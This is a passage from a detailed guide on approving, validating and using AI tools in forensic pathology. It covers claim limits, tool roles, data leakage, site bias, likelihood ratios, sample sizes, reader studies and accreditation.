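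| Users | Forensic pathologists who have completed the training; investigators and coroners may not run the tool | Compare logins with training records |
| Cases excluded | Arteries with visible decay, and any kind of artery missing from the office's tests, such as one with a stent; the pathologist measures these by hand | Look up the state of the body for each logged case |
| Form of output | A percentage with its plausible range, and the map of pixels the tool filled in by rule; readings from 66% to 81% also need a hand tracing | Find the readings in that band and check that each has a tracing |
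| Claims barred | Nobody may cite the output as showing reduced blood flow, a heart attack, or a cause or manner of death, or use a low reading as a reason to stop sampling | Search reports for sentences that mention the tool |
| Override | The pathologist who signs the report may replace the figure without asking anyone, and records her own figure and the reason | Compare the figures in the log with those in the reports |

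The band from 66% to 81% covers the readings the tool could give for an artery exactly at the 75% threshold, based on its margin of error in testing.

The rule on overrides matters because, as Osborne argues, people can oversee a tool only if they have the authority, time, training and information to challenge it. A junior pathologist who needs the chief's permission to reject a tool's figures will probably accept doubtful ones.

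Writing down the exclusions also shows an office how much it will be able to use the tool. Pigaiani and colleagues rejected more than half of their artery sections. If an office's slides are no better, its exclusions will rule out as large a share, and the office would be wise to check this before buying the tool.

### The four claim levels of FORENS-AI

The row on barred claims is the hardest to write, because a pathologist can go from a measurement to a cause of death in a few small steps. The pathologist reads "78% narrowed", writes "severe coronary disease", and concludes "died of coronary disease". Montana and colleagues call this claim escalation and consider it the most significant error in forensic use of AI. In October 2026 they proposed FORENS-AI, a framework for limiting what a report may claim based on software that reads slides.

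One framework divides a tool's claims into four levels. Level 1 is detection and measurement, such as "37 diatom-like objects were detected". Level 2 is classification of tissue, such as a finding that heart muscle looks compatible with established scarring. Level 3 covers time and mechanism, such as how old a wound is or whether the heart was short of blood. At level 4, a system combines evidence from the whole case, points out contradictions and ranks hypotheses about the cause or manner of death. Even at this level, only the expert may certify the death.

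An output must pass three checks, which Montana and colleagues call gates, before it reaches the report. The slide gate checks whether the image is good enough for the particular task. A slide may be fit for counting glomeruli but too decayed for classifying cell nuclei. A good result on one criterion cannot make up for a critical failure on another, so a perfectly focused slide of badly decayed muscle still fails. When a slide fails, the tool abstains (gives no output), and the pathologist examines the original slide.

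The case gate checks whether the slide results hold true for the dead person as a whole. If a program marks 40 image tiles from the same patch of inflammation, they count as one finding. The system displays supporting findings, contradictions and missing evidence separately and does not combine them into a score that could be mistaken for a probability. It also refers a case to the pathologist if it differs from those the system was tested on, for instance because of unusual decomposition or a new scanner.

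The claim gate then limits the wording to the highest level at which the tool has been shown to work. For the man at the foot of the stairs, it could allow "estimated narrowing is 78%" but not "narrowing sufficient to explain the collapse."

### Why success at one level does not carry over

Suppose the coronary tool measured every artery perfectly, and that 60% of men who die of coronary disease have an artery narrowed by at least 75%, as do 20% of men of the same age who die of something else. Such an artery is then three times as probable if the man died of coronary disease as if he did not, a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. This ratio depends on how common narrowed arteries are in the two groups, so a more precise tool cannot raise it above 3. To learn those percentages, researchers need deaths whose causes they established without relying on the narrowing. Testing the tool against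 hand tracings does not provide this information.

Each level therefore needs its own test. A tracing is enough to test a measurement, but testing a claim about when an injury happened requires cases where the time is known. Montana and colleagues add that a tool may move up a level only after independent validation at all the levels below. This rule makes sense for software that works in steps, but it is harder to apply to a neural network that estimates time since death directly from a slide, because the network produces no intermediate measurement or tissue class to validate.

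Montana and colleagues state that nobody has validated FORENS-AI. They do not offer it as a standard or recommend it for current casework, and they set no numerical thresholds. They plan a study at several centres and suggest measuring the share of AI-generated statements that go beyond the highest level the evidence supports. It is still only a hypothesis that systems limited in this way produce fewer unsupported statements about causes without missing many more relevant findings.

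An office can use the four levels for its list of barred claims without waiting for that study, because the distinction between measuring an artery and explaining a death is sound whatever the results. The case for adopting the gates now is weaker, because they depend on software that can flag its own unreliable cases. Montana and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates may fail on exactly the unfamiliar material for which they are needed.

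### Five roles for a tool

The claim level does not show how much damage a wrong output can do. "No fracture detected" is a level 1 statement, but if an office releases a body because of it, the investigation can end there. An office therefore also has to specify the tool's role, meaning the point at which its output enters the work. Osborne similarly argues that, in forensic laboratories generally, a tool that summarises administrative letters carries less risk than one that decides which evidence to test first.

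| Role | Example | If the output is wrong | Who can still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | A program sorts scans into bodies that need an autopsy and bodies that don't | The body leaves without an autopsy | Often nobody |
| First reader | A program marks fractures before the pathologist opens the scan | She starts from a false finding or skips an unmarked area | The pathologist, if she reads the whole scan |
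| Second reader | The program runs after she has recorded her findings | She drops a correct finding or adds a false one | Anyone who compares her first record with the final one |
| Measurement | A program calculates the narrowing of an artery | A borderline artery falls on the wrong side of a threshold | Anyone who traces the stored image |
| Drafting | A program turns dictation into a report | The report contains an invented sentence or lacks a finding | Anyone who compares the draft with the recording, if the office keeps it |

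Using the tool as a second reader keeps the pathologist's opinion independent but adds to her usual work, so an understaffed office will be tempted to use it as a first reader instead. A first reader saves time only if the pathologist looks less closely at whatever the tool did not mark, which is also how omission errors happen.

Rosbach and colleagues' tumour cell experiment suggests that a tool can still influence pathologists who see its output after making their own assessment, but recording that first assessment lets the office measure the influence.

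A tool meant for one role can also end up being used for another. If a pathologist doesn't sample the rest of an artery because the first section gave a reading of 20%, she has used a measuring tool for triage. The coronary statement therefore forbids using a low reading as a reason to stop sampling.

### Why triage needs the strictest limits

A forensic laboratory that puts an exhibit last in the queue can usually test it later, because the exhibit stays in storage. But a body goes to the family, and a second examination is rarely possible after burial or cremation.

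Homicides missed in triage are also hard to discover. Suppose a program clears 800 of 1,000 bodies, the office performs autopsies on the other 200, and 8 of the cleared people were strangled. The office will learn about every false alarm among the 200 but none of the 8 misses, so its records will make the tool look slightly overcautious when it has in fact missed 8 homicides.

Random autopsies on cleared bodies would reveal some misses, but they would take up the time that triage was supposed to save. If one in 100 cleared bodies was cleared wrongly, an office would have to autopsy about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. That is more than a year's work for one pathologist at the recommended limit of 250 autopsies a year.

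The best argument for triage software is that offices already triage without it, and not always well. Medical Brief's *Reducing US autopsy caseloads*, which retells a Boston Globe investigation, reports that the Massachusetts medical examiner's office performed 3,192 autopsies in 2017, or 44% of its cases. Within about five years, autopsies had fallen to 2,177, or about 27% of cases, compared with an average of 38% for its counterparts in other states. By these figures, the caseload grew by only about a tenth while autopsies fell by almost a third. In nearly 1,200 cases in one year, the office determined the cause and manner of death from records and photographs. In most such reviews, an investigator who is not a doctor examines and photographs the body, and a medical examiner then goes through the material.

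State officials said they still performed autopsies in suspicious deaths, unexplained deaths of infants and children, and cases likely to go to court. This policy can miss a homicide that doesn't look suspicious. James Gill, Connecticut's chief medical examiner, told the Globe that everyone in the field had seen an apparent overdose turn out at autopsy to be a strangling, which he called "the nightmare scenario". The Massachusetts figures are several years old and cover only one state, so they don't show how common such reviews are today.

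A scan and a program that looks for fractures could well be an improvement on a set of photographs, so it would be wrong to ban triage software outright, but an office can restrict it to adding examinations. The pathologist first decides, without the tool, which bodies need no autopsy. The program then runs on those bodies, and the office may use its output to send a body back for an autopsy but never to release one. An auditor can check this by comparing the time of the pathologist's decision with the time someone opened the output. The office should also keep the scan and blood samples of every body it releases, so that an expert can examine them later.

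Under this rule, the program can still affect who goes without an autopsy. In an office that can manage only ten a week, an extra one for a flagged body takes the place of another. Pathologists may also start to release more bodies because they expect the program to catch their mistakes. But strangling does not always break a bone, so a scan without a flag is no reason to feel safer about a release. An office would notice the rise in releases only if it tracked its autopsy rate before and after adopting the program.

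### Approving a project

The office needs a procedure for deciding whether to have the tool at all. In *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Forensic Science*, Stacey, Fleming and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing AI guidelines and found that they shared principles but lacked the detail an organisation needs to put them into practice. Their framework consists of a questionnaire, a guidelines document and a project register. They demonstrate it on Lumi Drug Scan, an AI system that detects illicit drugs in real time.

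The framework comes from New Zealand's public forensic science institute, now called PHF Science. Sheppard (2023), in *Institute of Environmental Science and Research inspired by the Algorithm Charter*, describes how staff use it there. The guidelines explain the purpose and the process. Staff use the questionnaire to take a project through assessment and approval, recording the risks and their planned responses at the design, development, piloting, implementation and monitoring stages.

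For the coronary tool, an office could begin the design stage by writing down the problem, such as that tracing arteries by hand takes too long, and drafting the intended-use statement. At the development stage, an office that buys the tool has to ask the maker which images it used to train the tool and which it excluded. In the pilot, pathologists would run the tool on closed cases and keep the results out of any report. Implementation would cover training staff and setting up logins. For monitoring, the office would name a person to review errors and overrides. The project could fail at any stage. The person who wants the tool should not be the one who approves it.

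Offices that buy a tool depend on what the seller tells them. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), written for US agencies, calls for rigorous independent validation rather than reliance on vendor claims alone, especially where errors could lead to wrongful detention, as a mistaken homicide ruling can. Osborne suggests asking before the purchase what happens when the human disagrees with the system. If the software has no field for recording a rejected figure, nobody will be able to count overrides later.

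The register may prove the most useful of the three parts. According to PHF Science's *ESR joins Charter bringing integrity to artificial intelligence use* (2023), the institute keeps one so that it knows which algorithms it uses, and where and how it uses them. A medical examiner's office could easily lose track, because a supplier can add a drafting function to the case management system in an ordinary update. The register also helps to identify tools that use one another's output. Responsible AI UK warns that linked systems can inherit and compound earlier errors. If three programs in a row are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right in only about 86% of cases.

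Approving a project does not determine what conclusions a single output can support. An office might approve the coronary tool after a careful pilot, and a pathologist might then run it on a torn section and write that the man died of coronary artery disease. Montana and colleagues designed FORENS-AI to address what individual outputs can support, and they describe it as a complement to frameworks such as Stacey's.

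### Where AI should stop

Specialists disagree about whether software should ever weigh explanations of a death. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* sets out the restrictive position for a neighbouring field, calling it "AI around the report". Under this approach, software may index documents, build chronologies, transcribe and summarise, because an expert can check the results against the sources and undo them. It should not generate or shape the reasoning or the opinion, which the expert must be able to justify under cross-examination. The Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses, similarly classes AI-generated analysis or opinion as an extreme risk, and document organisation and transcription as much lower risks.

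This position is weak because clerical tasks are not always easy to check. The same article cites a hospital study by Grolleau and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro invented something in only 2 of 100 summaries but left out relevant information in 25. Deciding what to leave out of a summary takes judgment, and a reader can easily miss an omission. Measuring an artery is not clerical work, yet a colleague can check the measurement in a few minutes. How easily someone can check the output is therefore a better criterion than whether the task sounds clerical.

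Others would let software go further. FORENS-AI includes hypothesis ranking at level 4, and SongCi already ranks diagnoses for single organs. *From understanding to justifying* provides a philosophical basis for this view by considering AI used to assess how strongly a piece of evidence supports one hypothesis over another. Experts may be justified in believing such a system if enough technical and scientific signs indicate that it is reliable. A court can rarely judge the technical details, so it would rely more on the expert's qualifications, on accreditation, and on whether the scientific community has debated the method and largely accepted it.

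The argument is reasonable for methods that have such a record, but software that ranks causes of death has none. Montana and colleagues themselves write that likelihood ratios for AI outputs would require independently judged cases and a representative set of alternative explanations, and that until such data exist, a model's probabilities do not measure the strength of evidence. For now, both sides would therefore keep a ranking out of a real case. They would disagree if a system proved reliable, because the restrictive side also objects on principle that an opinion must be the expert's own. A pathologist could answer that she already consults colleagues and textbooks and still owns her opinion. But she can ask a colleague for reasons and test them, whereas the reasons a language model generates may have little to do with how it produced its ranking.

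Level 4 also combines functions with very different risks. A ranking with "accident" at the top gives the pathologist an answer to anchor on, and she has no quick way to check it. A list of contradictions and missing evidence contains specific points she can look up. For the man on the stairs, it might include "bruise on left upper arm, no explanation recorded" and "no description of the hands". She can check both entries in a minute, and if the hands were indeed not described, she can go back to the mortuary and look at them.

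## Validating a tool before casework

An intended-use statement sets out what an office wants a tool to do. To learn whether the tool can do it, someone has to test it on the bodies, slides and scans the office handles and count the mistakes. Published studies cannot replace that test. Orsini and colleagues found that existing checklists for judging study quality fitted forensic AI poorly, so they did not use one to grade the 18 studies in their review.

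Suppose an office is considering a program that flags recent infarction on slides of heart muscle. If a man is found dead at the foot of the stairs, a flag would suggest that a heart attack made him fall, so a false flag could lead the office to classify a possible homicide as a natural death. The same validation steps apply to software that reads scans or classifies wounds.

### Fixing the version and choosing the cases

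A test result applies only to the version of the program that was tested, so the office first records the version number, the settings, the scanner, the stain and the score at which the program raises a flag. For a language model, it also records the instructions entered with each case. The supplier must agree not to change any of this until the test is over.

The office also writes down in advance which mistakes it will count and how many it will tolerate. Otherwise, someone can look at the results, change the score that triggers a flag, and make a mediocre tool look good on those cases.

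The office then gathers consecutive local cases, such as every closed case from January to June in which a pathologist sampled the heart. Taking them in order prevents anyone from choosing cases that suit the tool. Blurred slides, torn slides and slides of decomposed tissue stay in unless the intended-use statement excludes them, and the office reports how many slides it excluded and why.

Testing a program on hand-picked images can make it look much more accurate than it will be in casework. Suppose the program is right on 98% of clear slides and 70% of unclear ones, and that 40% of the office's slides are unclear. It will be right on about 87% of slides in casework, but a test on clear slides alone would give 98%. Montana and colleagues warn that cutting out the suspicious region beforehand has a similar effect, because the program doesn't have to find the region itself.

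### Setting the right answers without the tool

Each test case needs a reference answer, set by people who have not seen the tool's output. Two pathologists can read the slides separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The office should keep both original readings so it can measure how often the two agree. If they agree in 85% of cases, a tool that agrees with one of them in 85% is performing about as well as a colleague would. A much higher figure is reason to suspect that the tool's output and that pathologist's readings were not independent.

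Even when the program's output is hidden, the labels can be circular, because the pathologist who wrote the diagnosis may have relied on the same slide that the program receives. The problem is at least as bad for a language model that receives the investigator's report, because the ruling it has to match was also based partly on that report.

A tool's findings can be checked against evidence that the tool does not receive. For a heart attack, this could be a fresh clot in a coronary artery, or an electrocardiogram and blood tests done in a hospital shortly before death. For the direction of a gunshot, it could be video of the shooting, and for the time of death, the last use of a phone. Such evidence exists for only some people, and they may differ from the rest. For example, people who reached a hospital alive after a heart attack lived long enough for changes in the heart muscle to become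 visible. It is therefore better to report two results, one comparing the tool with pathologists' readings in all consecutive cases and one comparing it with the outside evidence in the cases that have it.

Sometimes the correct answer for a test case is known only as a range. If a woman was alive at six in the evening and a neighbour found her dead at noon the next day, she could have died at any time in those 18 hours. Montana and colleagues point out that this is common for both time since death and the age of wounds. They suggest scoring such tools by the size of the error and by how often the tool's stated range contains the true time, because a correct choice among a few broad categories is weak evidence of accuracy.

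They also warn against counting incompletely investigated cases as cases without the finding. If nobody sampled the heart, the file cannot show that the heart was normal.

### Keeping each person in one partition

Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model before the test. This happens easily in pathology, because software cuts each slide into many small tiles. If a developer divides the tiles at random between the training and test sets, tiles from one person end up in both. The model can then score well by matching a test tile to neighbouring training tiles from the same person.

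Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *AI slipping on tiles*, measured how much leakage inflates accuracy when image tiles from the same person appear in both the training and test sets. One of their collections, which is close to forensic work, contains 11 tiles of heart muscle from each of 209 people, and the task was to tell failing hearts from others. Accuracy on the test set was about 98% when tiles were divided at random and 91.5% when each person's tiles were kept together. For eight types of breast tumour, keeping each person's tiles together reduced accuracy from 94% to between 60% and 64%. For telling 11 organs apart, accuracy stayed above 99% either way. Leakage seems to inflate accuracy most on difficult tasks, which are the ones where a pathologist would most like help.

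Bussola and colleagues also describe a check in which the developer randomly shuffles the diagnoses among people and retrains the model. The model should then do no better than chance, because there is nothing left to learn. If it still scores well, it must be recognising the people.

Montana and colleagues apply the rule to everything from a body, so slides of one person's heart, lungs and kidneys all go into the same partition. An office that tests a finished product also needs to consider how the supplier developed it. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, traced patient identifiers through the public collections used to train and test programs that answer questions about slides. Every patient in one widely cited test set also appeared in another team's training set. In another collection, 83.1% of the patients in the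 test half were also in the training half. Most of these collections draw on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public US archive of tumour slides.

Forensic images are scarce, so several suppliers may well use the same few archives. An office can avoid testing a tool on its own training data by using slides from people who died after the supplier finished that version. It should still ask which institutions supplied the training cases, because a test at one of them is not external validation.

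### Models that learn the laboratory

Putting different patients in the training and test sets is not enough if their slides come from the same laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found one collection in which no patient appeared in both sets, but every test patient came from an institution that had also supplied training patients.

Slide images differ between laboratories because stains vary in colour and strength, and scanners vary in sharpness and file compression. If one hospital sends in most of the cases of a disease, a model can learn to identify the disease by recognising that hospital's images. In forensic work, a regional centre might scan the slides from suspicious deaths while a local mortuary scans those from natural deaths on a different scanner. A model trained on both sets could tell them apart without detecting any injuries.

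Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, tested how much of a model's success comes from such marks. They used slides of six cancers from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas and measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random case with a feature higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models identified the hospital that sent a slide with an average AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. The average stayed above 0.85 after every colour correction method they tried.

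The researchers then trained models to predict 58 features of the patients and tumours, first with slides from the same hospital allowed in both the training and test sets, then with each hospital's slides confined to one set. Separating the hospitals lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that the models could predict when hospitals overlapped, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer detectable. One of the largest losses was for patients' ancestry in breast cancer, where the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about what guessing would give. Ancestry differed greatly between hospitals, so a model that could identify the hospital from a slide could often predict the patient's ancestry.

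The average includes features that a pathologist can see, such as tumour grade, which were mostly unaffected. By analogy, a program that outlines a fracture is probably at less risk of this bias than one that estimates something no pathologist can read off the slide, such as the time since death. The fall in AUC may also slightly overstate the bias, because keeping hospitals apart removes real biological patterns that occur at only one of them.

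Newer models have the same weakness. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that turns any image into a list of numbers, on which developers then build tools for particular tasks. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 small images of five cancers from five institutions and ran them through ten such models. For each image they looked up the 50 others with the most similar numbers, and calculated:

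robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer / neighbours from the same institution

Only one model had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2's index was 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's numerical output identified the institution correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. When Phikon-v2 led to a wrong cancer type, the nearest images responsible for the mistake came from the same institution as the misclassified image in over 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

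PathoROB, a later benchmark, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Its index counts only neighbours that share the disease but not the centre, or the centre but not the disease. The index is the proportion of these that match on disease, from 0 to 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that twenty models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 and that none was fully robust. Montana and colleagues add that the centre could be identified from the models' numbers with an average accuracy of 88% to 98%.

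Developers can reduce the problem by training a model further on images of the same tissue under different stains and scanners, which teaches it to give matching spots similar numbers. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), this raised the PathoROB robustness index in all seven models tested, from a range of 0.470–0.861 to 0.836–0.909. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, also found encouraging robustness in some models, especially when the training included a few slides with varied stains.

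All of this evidence comes from clinical slides, mostly of tumours. Montana and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in post-mortem tissue because that tissue varies more. This is likely, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### How many flags are right

After taking these precautions, the office can run the program and count its errors. Sensitivity is the share of people with the finding whom the program flags. Specificity is the share of people without the finding whom the program does not flag. Suppose both are 90%, and 50 of 1,000 people had a recent infarction.

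| | Infarction | No infarction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No flag | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags (32%) are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because people without an infarction outnumber those with one 19 to 1. If half the people in the test set had an infarction, 90% of the flags would be correct. Many forensic studies use balanced test sets, so a pathologist who assumes each flag is as reliable as the published accuracy will trust the flags far too much.

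The likelihood ratio, already used for narrowed arteries, separates what the tool adds from how common the finding is. For a flag, the formula is:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

Before the program runs, the odds of an infarction are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies the odds by 9, which gives 9 to 19, again a probability of 32%. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, which lowers the probability from 5% to 0.6%. By the same formula, the hypothermia program's published results imply that a flag multiplies the odds by only about 3.7.

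The ratio also depends on the alternative to infarction. If the program flags 10% of all hearts without infarction but 40% of decomposed ones, and its sensitivity stays at 90%, a flag on a decomposed heart has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25. A pathologist choosing between infarction and decay needs that figure rather than the overall ratio of 9.

### Why a confidence score is not a likelihood ratio

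Many programs display a score such as "infarction, 0.90". A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 90 of every 100 cases scored 0.90 have the finding. Even a calibrated score depends on both the evidence on the slide and how common the finding was in the data used to develop it.

Suppose the developer calibrated the score on a set of cases, half of which had an infarction. The starting odds were 1 to 1, and a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence from the slide has a likelihood ratio of 9. In an office where 5% of hearts have a recent infarction, that ratio gives a probability of 32%, although the screen still shows 0.90. If 80% of the developer's cases had an infarction, the starting odds were 4 to 1, and the same score means a likelihood ratio of only 2.25.

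An office cannot simply correct for this on paper, because calibration often fails on new material. In an experiment cited by the fine-tuning study, scanning the same slides on different devices barely changed the AUC but shifted the calibration. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner raises every score by 0.1, the order stays the same, but more cases pass the threshold for a flag. The study's own training method also made several models more robust but worsened their calibration, so a supplier's claim of better robustness does not show that a tool's scores can be trusted.

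To turn a score into a likelihood ratio, an office has to compare how often that score occurs in the two groups. In the notation of Montana and colleagues:

LR(e) = f(e | H₁) / f(e | H₀)

Here *e* is the score, H₁ is the hypothesis that the finding is present, H₀ is the alternative, and *f* describes how common each score is under a given hypothesis. If scores between 0.85 and 0.95 occur in 20% of hearts with infarction and 4% of hearts without it, a score in that band has a ratio of 5. Estimating a ratio for each band takes many more cases than estimating a single ratio for all flags, since each band needs enough cases with and without the finding. Until an office has them, it can use the score to decide which slides to look at first, but should not report it as a measure of how strong the evidence is.

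### How many cases are enough

A tool that makes no mistakes in 30 cases could still have an error rate of about 10%. If it erred in one case out of ten, the chance of 30 correct answers in a row would be 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%. With an error rate of 5%, the chance is 21%, so about one in five offices that tested such a tool on 30 cases would see no mistakes.

When a test produces no errors, the highest error rate still plausible at the usual 95% level is 3 divided by the number of cases, which is 10% for 30 cases and 1% for 300. A tool that makes six errors in 300 cases has a measured error rate of 2%, but the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The office should report this interval whenever it reports the rate.

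The precision of an estimate depends on the number of people used to calculate it, which is usually smaller than the total. In the example with 1,000 people, the sensitivity estimate uses only the 50 who had an infarction. Finding 45 of them gives a sensitivity of 90%, with an interval from about 78% to 97%. The specificity estimate uses the other 950 people, so its interval is narrower, from about 88% to 92%. The likelihood ratio of 9 has an interval from about 7 to 11.

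To show that a tool misses no more than about 1% of infarctions, an office would need to test it on about 300 infarction cases, and the tool would have to detect them all. If 5% of cases involve an infarction, the office would need 6,000 consecutive cases to find that many. The Oklahoma office, which performed 1,767 autopsies in 2023, would need more than three years. Offices can pool their cases or add older cases with known infarctions to the consecutive ones. The added cases help estimate sensitivity, but offices have to exclude them when calculating what share of the tool's flags are correct, because they make infarctions look more common than they are.

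Counting slides instead of people makes a test look larger than it is. Ten slides from one body share the same decay, fixing and staining, so if the tool fails on one, it will often fail on the others. A test on 300 slides from 30 people may be little more informative than a test on one slide from each. Montana and colleagues want researchers to calculate a minimum number of cases for each study from how common the finding is, how precise the answer must be, how many cases they will exclude, how the cases cluster by person and centre, and which groups they will analyse separately.

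### Testing by decomposition and scanner

A tool's overall accuracy depends on the mix of bodies it is used on. If a tool is right for 95% of fresh bodies and 70% of decomposed ones, its overall accuracy is 90% when a fifth of the bodies are decomposed. The same tool will have a lower overall accuracy after a hot summer, when more bodies are decomposed.

The office chooses how to group cases before it sees any results. The first grouping is by decomposition, and the person who grades it must not know the tool's output. Other obvious groupings are by time from death to tissue fixation, by scanner, and by whether anyone attempted resuscitation. The developers of the glomerulus counter and of the Jefferson County wound model excluded badly decomposed bodies, so an office that receives many of them would have to test the tool on them itself. If it has only 30 such bodies and sees no errors, the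 true error rate for that group could still be 10%. If that is too high, the intended-use statement has to exclude the group until more cases are available.

The effect of scanning is easier to isolate, because an office can scan the same slides twice. The tissue is identical, so any change in the output comes from the scanning. To test stains, a laboratory can cut neighbouring slices from one block and stain them in different batches. These slices match closely but do not contain exactly the same cells. In both tests, the office should count how many cases gain or lose a flag, because large shifts in opposite directions can produce an average change of only one point.

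### Deciding when the tool must abstain

The office also has to decide when the tool should give no output. Montana and colleagues propose three triggers for abstention besides faulty slides and unfamiliar cases: a list of possible answers too long to be useful, strong disagreement between separately trained models, and missing evidence, as when someone asks for a conclusion that depends on toxicology before the results are in.

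Each trigger needs a limit, and a stricter limit reduces errors but makes the tool abstain more often. Suppose a tool that answers all 1,000 cases makes 100 mistakes, and 60 of them are among the 200 cases it is least sure about. If it abstains on those 200, it makes 40 mistakes in 800 answers, so its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but pathologists must read the other 200 cases without its help. An office needs to look at both the error rate and the number of abstentions, because a supplier could advertise a tiny error rate for a tool that answers only easy cases.

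The office should set the limit on one set of cases and measure the error rate on another, because a limit that fits one set well will usually do less well on the next. It also helps to test the tool on material it ought to reject, such as putrefied muscle, a badly out-of-focus slide, or liver labelled as heart. If it returns "infarction, 0.97" for the liver, the office cannot rely on it to reject unsuitable material, and a person will have to screen the slides beforehand.

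### Testing the pathologist and the tool together

A tool can pass all these tests and still make the office's opinions worse, because those opinions depend on how pathologists use its output. A reader study measures how the tool affects them. Such studies have had good results in clinical medicine. Montana and colleagues cite one in which AI assistance improved pathologists' grading of prostate biopsies.

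In a crossover study, every pathologist reads every case both with and without the tool, and half of them do so in the opposite order. This prevents practice from counting as a benefit of the tool, as it may have done in the tumour cell experiment. An office could divide its test cases into sets A and B, and its pathologists into two groups:

| | First session | Second session, after a break |
|---|---|---|
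| Group 1 | Set A alone, set B with the tool | Set A with the tool, set B alone |
| Group 2 | Set A with the tool, set B alone | Set A alone, set B with the tool |

The break has to be long enough for pathologists to forget the cases. Two weeks is common in research, but a pathologist may remember a strange wound for years, so it is best to leave out the most memorable cases. The study should also present the tool as it will appear in casework. If pathologists will see its output only after recording their own opinion, the study has to follow the same order.

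The cases must include enough wrong outputs to measure how often participants accept them. The best source is the mistakes the tool made in the earlier tests, because pathologists will meet similar ones in casework. If there are too few, the office can plant some that resemble them. The office should mix wrong and right outputs from the start, unlike in the mammography experiment. Participants should know that the tool makes mistakes, but not how often or where. They may still be more careful during the study than at the end of a long day in the mortuary, so the study probably underestimates how often they would accept a wrong output in casework.

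Suppose five pathologists each read the same 60 cases, and the tool is wrong in 20 of them. Together, the pathologists see a wrong output 100 times. If they accept it 30 times, the erroneous acceptance rate is 30%. Without the tool, they might have given the same wrong answers 12 times, so the tool accounts for about 18 of the 30 errors.

The office has to weigh these errors against the gains. Suppose the pathologists are right in 88% of cases when working alone. With the tool, this rises to 96% when the output is right and falls to 70% when it is wrong. A third of the outputs in the study are wrong, far more than in casework, so the office must adjust for the real error rate. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, the net effect is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 18, a gain of 5.4 percentage points. If it is wrong in 40% of cases with decomposed bodies, the same calculation gives a loss of 2.4 points. The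 office would then have good reason to use the tool for fresh bodies but not for decomposed ones.

Few offices have enough pathologists for the study to give a precise result. With five people, one who accepts every output can change the result, so it would be better for neighbouring offices to run the study jointly. Montana and colleagues propose such studies for their own framework, measuring, among other things, changes of opinion, accepted errors, overrides and anchoring on the first output, but they have not yet run one.

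### What accreditation standards require

Two international standards cover most of the laboratories involved. Forensic testing laboratories, such as those that do toxicology, commonly work under ISO/IEC 17025, and medical laboratories, which may process the tissue, under ISO 15189. Both standards distinguish verification from validation. A laboratory verifies a method by confirming that it can achieve the performance someone else has already established, and validates a method by establishing for itself that the method suits a particular use.

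Verification is enough when a laboratory uses an established method as intended. Both standards require validation when a laboratory develops or modifies a method, or uses one outside its intended scope. A hospital program for detecting bleeding in living patients therefore needs validation when an office uses it on the dead, even if it is approved for hospital use.

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to record the validation procedure, the requirements, the results and a statement that the method is fit for its intended use. When a laboratory changes a validated method, it must determine whether the change affects the earlier validation results and, if so, validate the method again. A software update is therefore a reason to review the validation. A note in the standard allows laboratories to consider commercial software in general use sufficiently validated within its designed range.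 Because the note is in the clause on managing data, it would be a mistake to apply it to a program that interprets heart muscle.

Neither standard sets a number of cases or an acceptable error rate for validating AI, so an assessor can confirm that an office followed its own plan even if the plan called for only 30 cases. An office that examines bodies but runs no laboratory may fall outside both standards, in which case following them would be voluntary.

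## Using a tool in a case without deferring to it

A validated tool will still be wrong in some cases, and the pathologist has to notice which ones. Suppose a neighbour finds a 51-year-old man dead in his armchair. His brother tells the police that the man had complained of chest pain, and an officer writes "probable heart attack" on the referral form. A packet of oxycodone, a strong opioid, lies on the table. Toxicology will take three weeks, but once the slides are ready, the office's coronary tool reports in less than a minute that one artery is 78% narrowed. With that figure and the officer's remark, a pathologist could easily certify a natural death before the laboratory has tested the man's blood.

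Working through a case in a fixed order is meant to prevent this. The order below draws on the workflow that Montana and colleagues propose and on methods from other forensic fields. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for the individual steps varies a good deal.

| Step | Error it guards against | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the question and the alternative explanations | Letting the tool's output define the question | A few minutes | Proposal only |
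| 2. Examine the body, slide or scan | Missing what the tool does not flag | Much of the time the tool could have saved | Research on the order of information |
| 3. Write a provisional opinion | Anchoring on the tool's answer | Attachment to one's own first answer | Clinical experiments with mixed results |
| 4. Reveal the output | Seeing it too early, or taking it as more certain than it is | Software that can hold results back | Experiments, many of them disappointing |
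| 5. Compare the two | Accepting a wrong output, or mistaking a shared error for confirmation | Effort in every case, including those where the tool is right | Experiments outside forensic pathology |
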